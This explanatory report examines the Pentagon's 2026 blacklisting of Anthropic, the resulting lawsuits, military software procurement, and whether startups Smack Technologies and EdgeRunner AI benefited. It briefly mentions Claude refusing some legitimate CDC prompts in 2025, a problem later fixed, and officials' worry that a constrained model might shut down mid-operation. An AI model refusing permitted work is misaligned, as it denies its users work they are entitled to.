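# The Pentagon and small AI startups after the blacklisting of Anthropic

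## The dispute with Anthropic and how the Pentagon buys software

In March 2026 the United States Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, declared the artificial intelligence company Anthropic a risk to its supply chain and barred it from military contracts. Anthropic makes Claude, a family of large language models that the department had used since 2024. Anthropic wanted contract terms that ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, but the department would accept no limits beyond the law. Anthropic sued. A federal court in California has since ruled against the government, and another in Washington has ruled for it.

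The heads of two small companies, Smack Technologies and EdgeRunner AI, told Reuters that the military had become much more interested in their companies since the ban. Federal Times ran the 9 April story as *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (2026). To judge how far the Pentagon turned to startups, and how much the ban had to do with it, we need to know what the government banned and when, because the legal position changed several times that spring. We also need to know how the Pentagon buys software, since a company that meets with officials may still be far from having its system in military use.

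### How Anthropic lost its military business

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out the facts that neither side disputes. Intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also had access to Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

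Anthropic was one of four suppliers from the start. The same office made agreements with Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI that summer, each with the same ceiling as Anthropic's. But Anthropic had a head start on classified work, and says it was the first developer of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) to put them on the government's classified networks. Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had also described Anthropic's models as superior to the alternatives.

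Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than those for its ordinary customers. By January 2026 they allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. They had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing the terms. The limits therefore differed from refusals, in which the model itself declines a request. The government later pointed to a 2025 episode in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but that agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

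The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the department and Anthropic started to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI service. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy by instructing the department to write "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The instruction applied to small suppliers as much as to Anthropic, and it came almost two months before the ban.

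Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. An Anthropic executive who was there gave an account of the meeting that the government has not disputed. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government, and take Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin later pointed out that the two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

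The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies that already depended on it, like the Pentagon, six months to do so. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic.

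Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, Anthropic received notice of it on 4 March, and on 5 March the Pentagon announced that the designation was effective immediately, as Fortune (2026) reported. The department's chief information officer then told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days, or by about early September.

Even then the government kept dealing with Anthropic. On the morning of 4 March Michael was still sending Amodei contract language, and wrote that he thought they were "very close". On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would release a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work, and ten days later senior White House officials discussed possible collaboration with Amodei. According to news reports from about that time, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was starting to deploy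 Mythos.

### Two designations under two statutes

A supply-chain risk designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, and it bars the supplier's products from the military work it covers. Anthropic received two designations on 4 March, in separate letters that invoked different statutes, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Much of the confusion about whether the ban was "blocked" or "upheld" comes from treating the two designations as one.

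One letter relied on section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code. Congress passed the original version in 2010, out of concern that a globalised technology industry had left military networks open to attack. The section defines supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system, meaning one used for purposes such as intelligence, command of forces or weapons. The Secretary of Defense may keep a supplier out of such systems, but must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The section gives him no power over other agencies. It also does not let him forbid all contractors to deal with a company, the ban Hegseth had announced on X.

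The other letter relied on section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A company that wants to fight an exclusion under this act must instead petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the notice (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in each court.

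Anthropic won at every stage in California. On 26 March Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation until the court decided the case. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and the two sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by denying it a hearing. She also found that Hegseth had violated section 3252. The government's entire case for the designation was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated three days after Hegseth's announcement. By the summer the government's lawyers had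 conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

Anthropic lost in Washington, where three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April, in an *Order* (2026), to suspend the section 4713 designation while they considered it. The judges said they were not deciding whether the designation was lawful, and called the questions novel and difficult. They based their decision on a comparison of harms, weighing a financial loss to a single company against a court telling the military which AI supplier to keep during an active conflict. They agreed to hear the case quickly.

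The department reaffirmed the designation in early June, as Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*. On 25 September the appeals court upheld it by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, which thought it reasonable to designate a company that had refused the two uses and worried that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

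On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands unless the full court sets it aside. Anthropic has defeated one designation but remains barred from Pentagon work under the other.

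When the startups' story appeared on 9 April, the section 4713 designation was in force, and the D.C. Circuit had declined to suspend it the day before. Judge Lin had enjoined the section 3252 designation two weeks earlier, so the story's statement that a judge had temporarily blocked the blacklisting in late March was true only of that designation. Anthropic could not sell to the department, and contractors could not use Claude on defence contracts, as MeriTalk reported at the time. Contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers, and the injunction left other federal agencies free to deal with Anthropic.

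The ban was in place and had already had effects. Defence contractors whose products used Claude had begun to reassess their reliance on it in March, before either court had ruled, and many were looking for a way to stop using it. Trade associations told the California court of terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. But the department did not need a designation to change suppliers. Lin's injunction did not require it to use Claude and allowed it to move to other AI providers by any lawful means, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with a handover. Even without the blacklisting, Anthropic could have lost the work over the quarrel about "all lawful uses". A startup that gained from Claude's departure may have done so because of the quarrel as much as the ban, and the two happened too close together for their effects to be easily separated.

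### From a first contract to production money

Even with Anthropic blacklisted, a small software company that wants to take its place has to obtain a first contract, a prototype award, a security approval and money for production. The order varies, and companies often pursue several of these at once.

A startup's first Pentagon contract is usually small. Many startups begin with the Small Business Innovation Research programme, which pays for a feasibility study and then for development. Others answer an open call from an office such as the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon. Meetings and demonstrations come before any of this and do not commit the government to buying anything.

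For prototypes, the department often uses an Other Transaction agreement, a type of contract that Congress has exempted from most of the ordinary procurement rules. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement was one of these, so even the best-established AI supplier was formally building a prototype. The sum announced for such a deal is normally the most the government may spend, and the amount it has committed can be far lower. Much of the value for a startup is the chance of a production contract, which the department can award without a second competition if it chose the company through a competition and the prototype succeeds.

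Security approval is a separate process with its own officials. Before a system runs on a military network, it needs an authority to operate. Assessors check the system against a long list of security controls, such as encryption, user accounts and activity logging. A senior official of the organisation responsible for the system then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The approval covers a specific system in a specific environment. If the Army has approved a program, the Navy may reuse the Army's test evidence, but a Navy official still has to approve the program.

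Work on classified material also requires a facility clearance, like the one that took Anthropic 18 months. A company cannot apply for one on its own; a government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it. A new firm may struggle to find a sponsor without classified work, which it cannot do until it has a clearance. Companies can pay for help with part of the burden. Second Front, one of the companies in the Federal Times story, sells technology firms help with meeting the requirements for secure Pentagon networks.

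Impact Levels describe how sensitive the data in a cloud service may be. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's computing, defines them in its Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide:

| Level | Data it covers |
|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information and other unclassified data of low sensitivity |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which the law or government policy protects |
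| IL5 | More sensitive controlled unclassified information, and unclassified national security systems |
| IL6 | Information classified up to Secret |

IL6 covers data classified up to Secret, though people often take it to mean top secret. The guide leaves anything higher to separate rules. A company with an IL6 approval can have its software on the military's Secret network, where a good deal of operational planning takes place, but not on top-secret systems. Claude's June 2025 authorisation covered IL4 and IL5, the two highest levels for unclassified data, so its classified work needed separate approvals.

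An Impact Level is also different from an authority to operate. The agency authorises a cloud service at a level, but the organisation that wants to run a particular system on that service must still grant that system an authority to operate. A model that runs on a laptop with no cloud connection needs one too, although the levels were designed for cloud services and fit it less neatly. A startup's announcement that it has "achieved IL6" therefore leaves unclear who gave the approval, which system it covers, and whether it belongs to the startup or to the platform its software runs on.

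Production money is often the hardest to get. Prototypes usually draw on research budgets, but buying a system for thousands of users draws on other accounts, which the armed services plan about two years ahead and Congress has to fund. A prototype can work well and win over the soldiers who test it, then wait for funding that nobody requested in time. Defence investors call this gap the valley of death. A company stuck in it may have contracts, approvals and satisfied users but no lasting income from the military.

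### Smack Technologies and EdgeRunner AI

Smack Technologies is a company of 19 people in El Segundo, near Los Angeles. Andrew Markoff co-founded it and is its chief executive. Its planning software uses AI to produce courses of action, the candidate plans from which a commander chooses. The company is far smaller than the seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, whose AI systems the Pentagon has since agreed to put on its classified networks, as reported in Air Force Times' *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*.

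EdgeRunner AI is a startup co-founded and run by Tyler Saltsman, an Army veteran. It makes language models for military users that run on local hardware, such as a laptop or a ship's server, without a network connection. The company had been waiting more than a year for a Space Force contract to get through the Pentagon's process, according to the Reuters story in The Star, *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (2026).

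## What company founders and officials said

Most of the evidence that small companies gained from Anthropic's exclusion comes from people who run those companies or sell services to them. In the 9 April Reuters story in The Star, Mike Stone quoted Markoff, Saltsman and Tyler Sweatt, the chief executive of Second Front. He also quoted an unnamed Pentagon official and cited an earlier conversation with an unnamed Pentagon technologist. He quoted nobody from the Marine Corps, the Navy or the Space Force, although the founders said all three had started to move faster.

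### What each of them claimed

Smack won a Marine Corps contract in March 2025 and by October had delivered a prototype of software for doing months of operational planning in about 15 minutes. The project then stalled until early 2026. Markoff said that within weeks of the break with Anthropic, the Marines invited Smack to several meetings about how fast the software could go into production that year. He said the military was asking for more demonstrations, and that U.S. Special Operations Command got in touch almost immediately.

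Reuters described the change at the Marine Corps as an acceleration of more than a year, but the story's dates are inconsistent. Reuters placed the budget for full production in fiscal year 2027, "meaning October 2027 at the earliest", but that federal fiscal year began on 1 October 2026. If the fiscal year is right, the production money was due about six months after the story appeared, and the Marines' new urgency would have saved Smack some months. The claim of more than a year could be right if the money was due in October 2027.

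Markoff had good reason to talk about military demand. Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* reported that his company, Smack, had announced $32 million of investment in early March. Stone reported that he credited the Anthropic fallout again in August, when the company was raising another $61 million.

Saltsman said the Space Force signed EdgeRunner's long-delayed contract within weeks of the dispute becoming public. "I can't prove that the Anthropic drama sped this up," he told Reuters, though he had "a sneaky suspicion it did". He had presented the same contract as proof of the company's "operational maturity" a few days earlier, in EdgeRunner AI's press release *EdgeRunner Wins Contract with U.S. Space Force*. EdgeRunner also reported that the Navy now met with it several times a week, up from once or twice a month.

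Saltsman said the military had told EdgeRunner that it could get IL6 security approval within three months. He put the normal wait at 18 months or more, which is plausible. The head of another government contractor told Reuters in March that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months, as Air Force Times (2026) reported. OpsLab, a software company, expected an IL5 approval to take up to two years and cost $1 million, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The three months were only a forecast, however, and EdgeRunner did not yet have the approval when Saltsman spoke.

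Saltsman competes with Anthropic and the other large AI companies. He was already questioning their proprietary models in August 2025, a month after the Pentagon signed agreements with four of them, according to Fox Business' *Former Army officer develops offline AI for military use*. In the same month as the Reuters story, he also gave Defense One (2026) an interview promoting WarClaw, an AI agent that searches databases and drafts briefings.

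Sweatt told Reuters that demand for fielding AI had risen massively since the designation, and that startups were coming to Second Front because the Pentagon wanted them to deploy quickly. Second Front sells startups faster deployment, so Sweatt benefits if they believe the military is in a hurry. He also isn't an independent source on EdgeRunner's progress, because in April 2025 Second Front announced a partnership to put EdgeRunner's AI agents on military hardware (Second Front Systems, 2025).

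The Pentagon official confirmed none of this, and said only that the department would keep deploying frontier AI through "strong industry partnerships", which could mean partnerships with OpenAI as well as Smack. The technologist said that the dispute, and the realisation that the department depended heavily on one AI provider, had forced it to diversify its suppliers. The technologist was the only one of the five who drew this connection without having something to sell, but was speaking about AI providers in general and did not mention small ones.

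The founders are reliable sources on their own dealings with the military. They know how often the Navy met them, what the Marines asked for and when the Space Force signed, and those customers could easily contradict a false claim. Saltsman's admission makes the rest of his account more credible because it weakened a story that was useful to him. But neither founder could know why an official had asked for a meeting. Even if officials mentioned Anthropic, they may have been explaining a decision they had already made for other reasons. Reuters also chose companies with good news, and its story leaves out AI startups that noticed no change.

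Three executives also cannot tell us how large the shift was. More meetings at a 19-person company may mean very little in a budget the size of the Pentagon's. The 100 companies on one annual list of leading defence startups received 0.5% of the department's contract obligations last year, according to Axios' *Defense-tech diversifies as "voracious" investors pour in* (2026). By contrast, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) found that nine AI firms that had won recent awards from the Pentagon's AI office, or owned large stakes in the winners, had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for defence work in the last fiscal year. Both figures cover the period before the ban, and the startups would have to gain a great deal to change this balance.

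### The argument from dependence on one supplier

The argument for crediting the dispute is that the Pentagon relied on a single AI supplier, the dispute exposed this, and officials therefore hurried small suppliers along.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, has repeatedly said that the Pentagon relied on one supplier. "We had one primary provider," he told a conference on 17 March, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic*. In September he went further, saying the department had been "solely reliant on one model" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

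Michael was right about the department's dependence on Anthropic for classified work, but not about the department as a whole. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified settings until shortly before the ban. But *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that the department also made agreements with three other AI companies in July 2025. Its unclassified service, GenAI.mil, started with Google's Gemini that December. Michael also has a stake in how this dependence is judged, because he wrote the memorandum behind the designation, and his alarm looks more reasonable the more the department depended on Anthropic.

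There is also good evidence that the quarrel made leaders worry about this dependence, though Michael says the worry began before the ban. After American forces captured Venezuela's president Nicolás Maduro in early January, Anthropic asked the software company Palantir whether the forces had used Claude in the raid. Anthropic called the question routine. Michael took it as a sign that Anthropic might cut off access, or that a refusal might leave troops exposed in the next operation. He told Hegseth, and on a podcast in March he called the result a "whoa moment" for the Pentagon's leadership.

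By then, though, the department already planned to use more suppliers. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth, in a January speech, promised the world's leading AI models on every classified network "very soon" and called this long overdue. Michael said in September that relying on one model had been a mistake, with or without a dispute. The ban mainly added a deadline to the existing plan. On 17 March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month to start moving off the Anthropic products then in use in operations against Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). eWeek's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute* also quotes him as saying that engineers had begun work on several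 other models.

The premise about small suppliers has much less support. Michael refers to large companies when he talks about ending the dependence. In March he named OpenAI, Google and xAI as the alternatives and said the models were proving largely interchangeable. In May he called new agreements with big technology companies a "counterstatement" to the conflict with Anthropic, according to Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026). The officials and contractors who spoke to Reuters for its 19 March story also saw a choice between switching to OpenAI, Google or xAI and keeping open a way back to Claude. Michael said in March that he hoped for "new entrants" to the defence business, but he expected reforms to the buying process to attract them.

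The dispute could still have helped small companies, because it raised a worry that switching to another large supplier would not remove. A company that runs its model in its own data centre can withdraw it, and the user needs a working connection to reach it. A model on the military's own hardware avoids both problems. Jason Rathje, a former Air Force acquisitions officer who now works for the startup webAI, told Defense One that defence organisations want control over the model, the data and the infrastructure. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) attributes the Pentagon's dependence on AI companies to a decades-long shift towards private suppliers of military technology. On that view, replacing Claude with ChatGPT does little to reduce the dependence.

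Some officers may have reached the same conclusion and called EdgeRunner. Sherman Williams, an investor in defence startups, said in March that he was seeing strong interest from military customers, especially Special Operations Command and Indo-Pacific Command. That fits what Markoff said about Special Operations Command, but Williams profits when such companies do well. No named official has said publicly that the break with Anthropic led the department to speed up a small company's contract.

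### Other reasons to hurry

Saltsman told Reuters that the faster security approval was also partly due to pressure from Pentagon leaders to cut through procurement bureaucracy. That pressure began well before the ban. In November 2025 Hegseth announced that he would put the whole buying system on a "wartime footing", Newsday reported. The accompanying strategy promised lower barriers for new companies, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

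Faster buying does not necessarily help newcomers, however. Bloomberg Government's *Thousands of Pentagon Vendors Operate Mostly Without Competition* (2026) found that Army, Navy and Air Force spending with companies that won at least 90% of their money without competition rose 57% in fiscal 2025, to $97 billion, and described a surge of money to a shrinking core of suppliers. So the push for speed explains a quick signature or approval better than it explains the military's sudden interest in companies it had ignored.

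The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January explains more of that interest. In this memorandum, Hegseth ordered the "any lawful use" clause and launched seven projects. One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for military decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Smack's software does work of this kind. Hegseth wanted the seven projects to reach users within six months, and gave each military department and combatant command 30 days to choose at least three more of its own. He also set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not in statute, and told officials to speed up authorities to operate.

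The 30 days ran out on 8 February. A service that had just chosen its projects would have been looking for suppliers in February and March even if Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms. But the memorandum does not promise contracts to small companies. Its praise for "small teams" is about how AI developers work, and its main emphasis is on getting the newest frontier models to troops.

The war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said AI planning let it find and strike targets at "the speed of thought", according to GovCIO Media. An officer who saw this might well have asked for planning software regardless of relations with Anthropic. Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran war speeds tie-up between tech start-ups and US military* linked the war to closer ties between the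 military and technology companies, although its main examples, Palantir, Anthropic and Anduril, are much bigger than Smack. By August, Markoff also attributed the urgency to the Pentagon's fear of a different war, in which an equally strong enemy would cut troops off from their operations centres.

Some of the progress may also have come from work that was nearly finished. Smack Technologies had delivered its prototype, and the Marines already planned to pay for production, so they would soon have needed to discuss a schedule. When Smack announced its funding in early March, it said it already had contracts with the Joint Fires Network and the Marine Corps Warfighting Lab. EdgeRunner's long-delayed Space Force contract might have come through that spring anyway. This is a weaker explanation for the Navy's more frequent meetings or the call from Special Operations Command, since several customers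 became more interested at about the same time.

### How to tell the explanations apart

A contract may have sped up for several of these reasons. But each reason would have affected different companies, or at different times, so records of awards and approvals for similar firms before and after February could show which mattered most.

| Explanation | Start | What the records would show if it mattered most |
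|---|---|---|
| Break with Anthropic | Late February 2026 | AI companies speed up from March, especially those whose products can do Claude's work; other defence startups do not |
| Procurement reform | November 2025 | New suppliers of every kind speed up from the winter |
| AI strategy | 9 January 2026 | AI companies speed up before the ban, especially on the strategy's projects |
| War with Iran | 28 February 2026 | Suppliers of planning tools and munitions speed up from March, whether or not they sell AI |
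| Work already under way | 2025 | Companies with finished prototypes or pending contracts move ahead; similar companies without them do not |

The ban and the war came a day apart, so dates alone cannot separate their effects. Comparing the kinds of products the Pentagon bought is more useful. In May the Pentagon announced multiyear arrangements to buy low-cost missiles from companies including Castelion, CoAspire and Zone 5, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Those deals had nothing to do with replacing Claude, so the department was willing to move quickly with young companies for other reasons. But a country at war needs missiles more urgently than office software, so a closer comparison would be with startups whose AI does something Claude never did for the military, such as steering drones.

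Any count would also have to allow for existing growth. Federal obligations to investor-backed national security companies rose 22% in fiscal 2025, to $4.3 billion, according to Defense Daily's *Federal Spending On Venture And Private Equity-Backed Companies Increased In FY ‘25* (2026). A similar rise in 2026 would not be evidence that the blacklisting of Anthropic had an effect.

For the two companies in the Reuters story, internal documents would be better evidence than any comparison. The Space Force's contract file should show when EdgeRunner's agreement was ready to sign and whether anyone asked to speed it up. The Marine Corps would have needed to find money to start production early, and a request for that money would normally have included a reason.

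## What the contract and security records show

The Space Force and the Marine Corps have not published those files. No official record of either company's awards has come to light on USAspending and SAM.gov, the federal sites for spending and contract notices, or among the armed services' own announcements. The lack of records isn't suspicious. The Pentagon's daily list of new contracts leaves out small ones, as the title of ClearanceJobs' *Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above* indicates. Federal databases have historically covered Other Transaction agreements poorly, and the Pentagon holds back its contract data for 90 days, so an award from late October would not appear before late January.

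The dates and values below come mostly from the two companies' press releases and interviews. The companies may have overstated the size of their awards, but startups nearly always want people to know when they win a contract, so these two are unlikely to have kept quiet about a big one unless it was classified.

### Smack Technologies

Smack's history with the military is spread across the April Reuters story in The Star, Stone's August follow-up, the company's releases and two articles from the autumn: an interview in Military Times (2026) and Vincent's *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype* (2026).

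| Date | Event | Value |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Smack wins a Marine Corps contract for planning software | Undisclosed |
| October 2025 | Smack delivers the prototype | |
| 27 February 2026 | Hegseth announces the ban on Anthropic | |
| 2 March 2026 | Smack names the Joint Fires Network and the Marine Corps Warfighting Lab as customers | Undisclosed |
| Spring 2026 | The Marine Corps asks how fast the prototype can go into production | |
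| July 2026 | Smack announces prototyping contracts with the same two customers | "More than seven figures" together |
| September 2026 | Markoff says Smack has contracts with three service branches and is moving towards production | |
| 26 October 2026 | Smack announces a prototype agreement with Special Operations Command | Up to $7.5 million |

Smack won its Marine Corps contract a year before the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, so the ban cannot have been the reason. It can only have changed how fast the Marines moved once they had the prototype.

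Smack's work for the Navy and Air Force also seems to have started before the ban, although the company has not published dates for it. Smack already held contracts with both when Reuters spoke to Markoff in April. He described the work in Cerebral Valley's *Smack is Building the First Defense AI Lab for Decision Dominance*, an interview from around the time of the company's first funding announcement. The Marine Corps prototype covered plans for the next one to three months, the Air Force's covered the next one to four days, and the Navy's covered decisions during the fighting. By then Smack was already combining the three into one product, so it had probably been working on them for some time.

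The two contracts from July are harder to connect to the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Stone reported in August that Smack had announced them the month before. The Joint Fires Network is a Pentagon programme that links sensors and weapons across the services, and the Warfighting Lab runs the Marine Corps' experiments with new equipment and tactics. The Next Web's *Smack Technologies raises $61m* (2026) went further than Stone and presented the contracts as a result of the break, saying that months of courtship had "hardened into contracts".

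But Smack Technologies had named both customers in its funding announcement on Monday 2 March, and said it had already secured the contracts. Hegseth had announced the ban the previous Friday afternoon. The Pentagon does not award contracts over a weekend, so both customers must have signed with Smack before the ban.

Smack therefore most likely announced the contracts in July, some months after winning them. This fits YesPress' *Smack Technologies*, which dates both to 2025, though an unsigned profile is weak evidence by itself. The Warfighting Lab contract may be the Marine Corps contract of March 2025 under a more specific name. Alternatively, the two customers may have given Smack a second round of work in July. In that case the ban might have influenced the new money somewhat, but the money would still have come from existing customers. Smack reported contracts with three branches in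 both April and September.

The value of these contracts is also unclear. By "more than seven figures," Smack probably meant more than $1 million, since YesPress calls each of the two a seven-figure contract. Taken literally, the phrase means at least $10 million.

The agreement with Special Operations Command is the only award since the ban that clearly came from a new customer. Markoff said in April that the command got in touch almost immediately after the break with Anthropic. The award came eight months after the ban, as an Other Transaction agreement to build a prototype of Omega, Smack's planning software, for operations involving several military services. It is worth up to $7.5 million, but Smack has not disclosed how much the command has committed.

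Of Smack's contracts, this one fits the Reuters account best, but Special Operations Command had other reasons to contact the company. Vincent connects the deal to the command's wider effort to get frontier AI into use quickly, and the command was buying AI from other small companies that spring. Both of Smack's founders had also served in Marine special operations, so they were already known there.

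### Whether the Marine Corps saved a year

The claim that the Marine Corps sped up Smack's project by more than a year rests on two dates that do not match. Reuters equated fiscal 2027, when the Marines had planned to pay for full production, with October 2027 at the earliest. But a federal fiscal year is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 began in October 2026. The War Department, for example, was announcing its first round of fiscal 2026 projects in December 2025. October 2027 is the month after fiscal 2027 ends, so Reuters may have mistaken the end of the year for its beginning. Or the month may be right, and the Marines had planned on fiscal 2028.

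How much time the Marines stood to save depends on which date is right. If they had planned to start production on the first day of fiscal 2027, October 1, 2026, then starting in April 2026, straight after the spring meetings, would have saved six months. Starting in the last three months of 2026 would still have met the goal of production "this year" but would have saved no time.

If the plan was for October 2027, the same April start would have saved 18 months and a December start would have saved ten. Even with that planned date, the most favourable to the claim, the Marines had to begin production before October 2026 to save more than a year.

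The two readings are closer than they seem, because a service rarely spends its production money on the first day of the fiscal year. Congress often opens the year with a stopgap budget, which generally forbids starting production of anything new. Money planned for fiscal 2027 might not have reached Smack until the summer of 2027, and an April 2026 start would then have saved more than a year.

The Marines did not start in April, however. Markoff told Military Times in September that the company was still moving from prototyping to production. In late October he told Vincent that he expected Omega to go into production with several branches "in the coming months". By then fiscal 2027 had begun, and October 2027 was less than a year away. The Marine Corps could still get the software earlier than planned, but it can now get it more than a year early only if the original date was later than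 the one Reuters gave.

Markoff also told Reuters in April that the Marines wanted the prototype ready for combat operations in 2026. A unit can use a prototype in an operation without a production contract, so the Marines may have gained time that way. Neither the Marines nor Smack has said publicly that the prototype has been used in an operation.

### EdgeRunner AI

EdgeRunner has fewer awards, and only one is a contract under which the military is known to be paying the company.

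| Date | Event | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | EdgeRunner announces research agreements with Army and Air Force laboratories | None given |
| 6 April 2026 | EdgeRunner announces a six-month Space Force contract | Fixed price, undisclosed |
| 1 June 2026 | EdgeRunner announces an IL6 authority to operate from the Navy | None: an approval, not a purchase |
| 18 August 2026 | EdgeRunner and the Army announce a language model for soldiers | None given |

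Saltsman suspected that the Anthropic dispute had sped up the Space Force contract. According to EdgeRunner AI's *EdgeRunner Wins Contract with U.S. Space Force to Develop Domain-Specific AI Agents*, the customer is Space Systems Command, the part of the Space Force that develops and buys its equipment. The work supports the service's acquisition and integration office, which wants to use AI to speed up buying. EdgeRunner had six months to install its platform in the Space Force's IL5 computing environment. It also agreed to build AI agents for particular Space Force jobs, including one for acquisition staff.

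The contract has a firm fixed price, so EdgeRunner receives an agreed sum and bears the cost of any overrun. The company has not disclosed the sum. The work lasts only six months and is closer to a trial in an office than to equipping a force.

The contract also does not look like an emergency replacement for Claude. The Pentagon depended on Claude mainly for classified work, while this system handles unclassified data. Staff already had Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil for unclassified work.

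EdgeRunner had been waiting for the contract for more than a year, so the Space Force must have been interested by early 2025, before the Pentagon signed its own agreement with Anthropic. As with Smack and the Marines, the dispute can only have affected the timing. The Space Force bought the software through the Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace, an online catalogue that the Pentagon's AI office runs so that officials can buy from companies it has already assessed without holding another competition. That makes the long wait a little surprising, and its cause may have had nothing to do with AI policy.

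The six months ended in early October, and no renewal or larger contract has become public. An extension would be better evidence of the Space Force's interest than the original contract, because its staff will have used the product by now.

The Navy's approval is the best evidence that something sped up. In the April Reuters story, Saltsman forecast a wait of three months, until 9 July, instead of the usual 18 months or more. EdgeRunner announced the approval on 1 June, less than eight weeks after the story.

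It is much less certain that the Navy did in under three months what normally takes 18. The 18 months presumably covers the whole process, from a company's first paperwork to an official's signature. EdgeRunner has not said when it began, and its engineers may have been preparing for months before Saltsman spoke to Reuters. In EdgeRunner AI's *U.S. Navy Awards EdgeRunner IL6 Authority to Operate*, he said the company had gone from its founding to IL6 in under two years, so the whole process could still have taken 18 months.

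EdgeRunner's software may also have been easier to approve than most products because it runs on the Navy's own machines. Companies usually seek IL6 for cloud services, which have data centres and outside connections that assessors have to check.

Saltsman thanked the Naval Information Warfare Center, which develops and tests the Navy's networks, for moving "at remarkable speed" and did not mention Anthropic. The Navy had to hurry regardless, because Hegseth had told officials in his January strategy to speed up authorities to operate.

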